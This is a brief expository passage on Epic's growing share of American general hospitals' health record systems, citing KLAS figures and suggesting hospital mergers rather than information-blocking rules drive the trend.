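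Eight years after Congress banned information blocking, hospitals were still moving to the largest vendor, Epic. The research firm KLAS found that Epic's share of American general hospitals rose from about 36% at the end of 2022 to 42% at the end of 2024. The rules may have had little to do with this growth, since hospitals that merge often move to a single system and many prefer Epic's.
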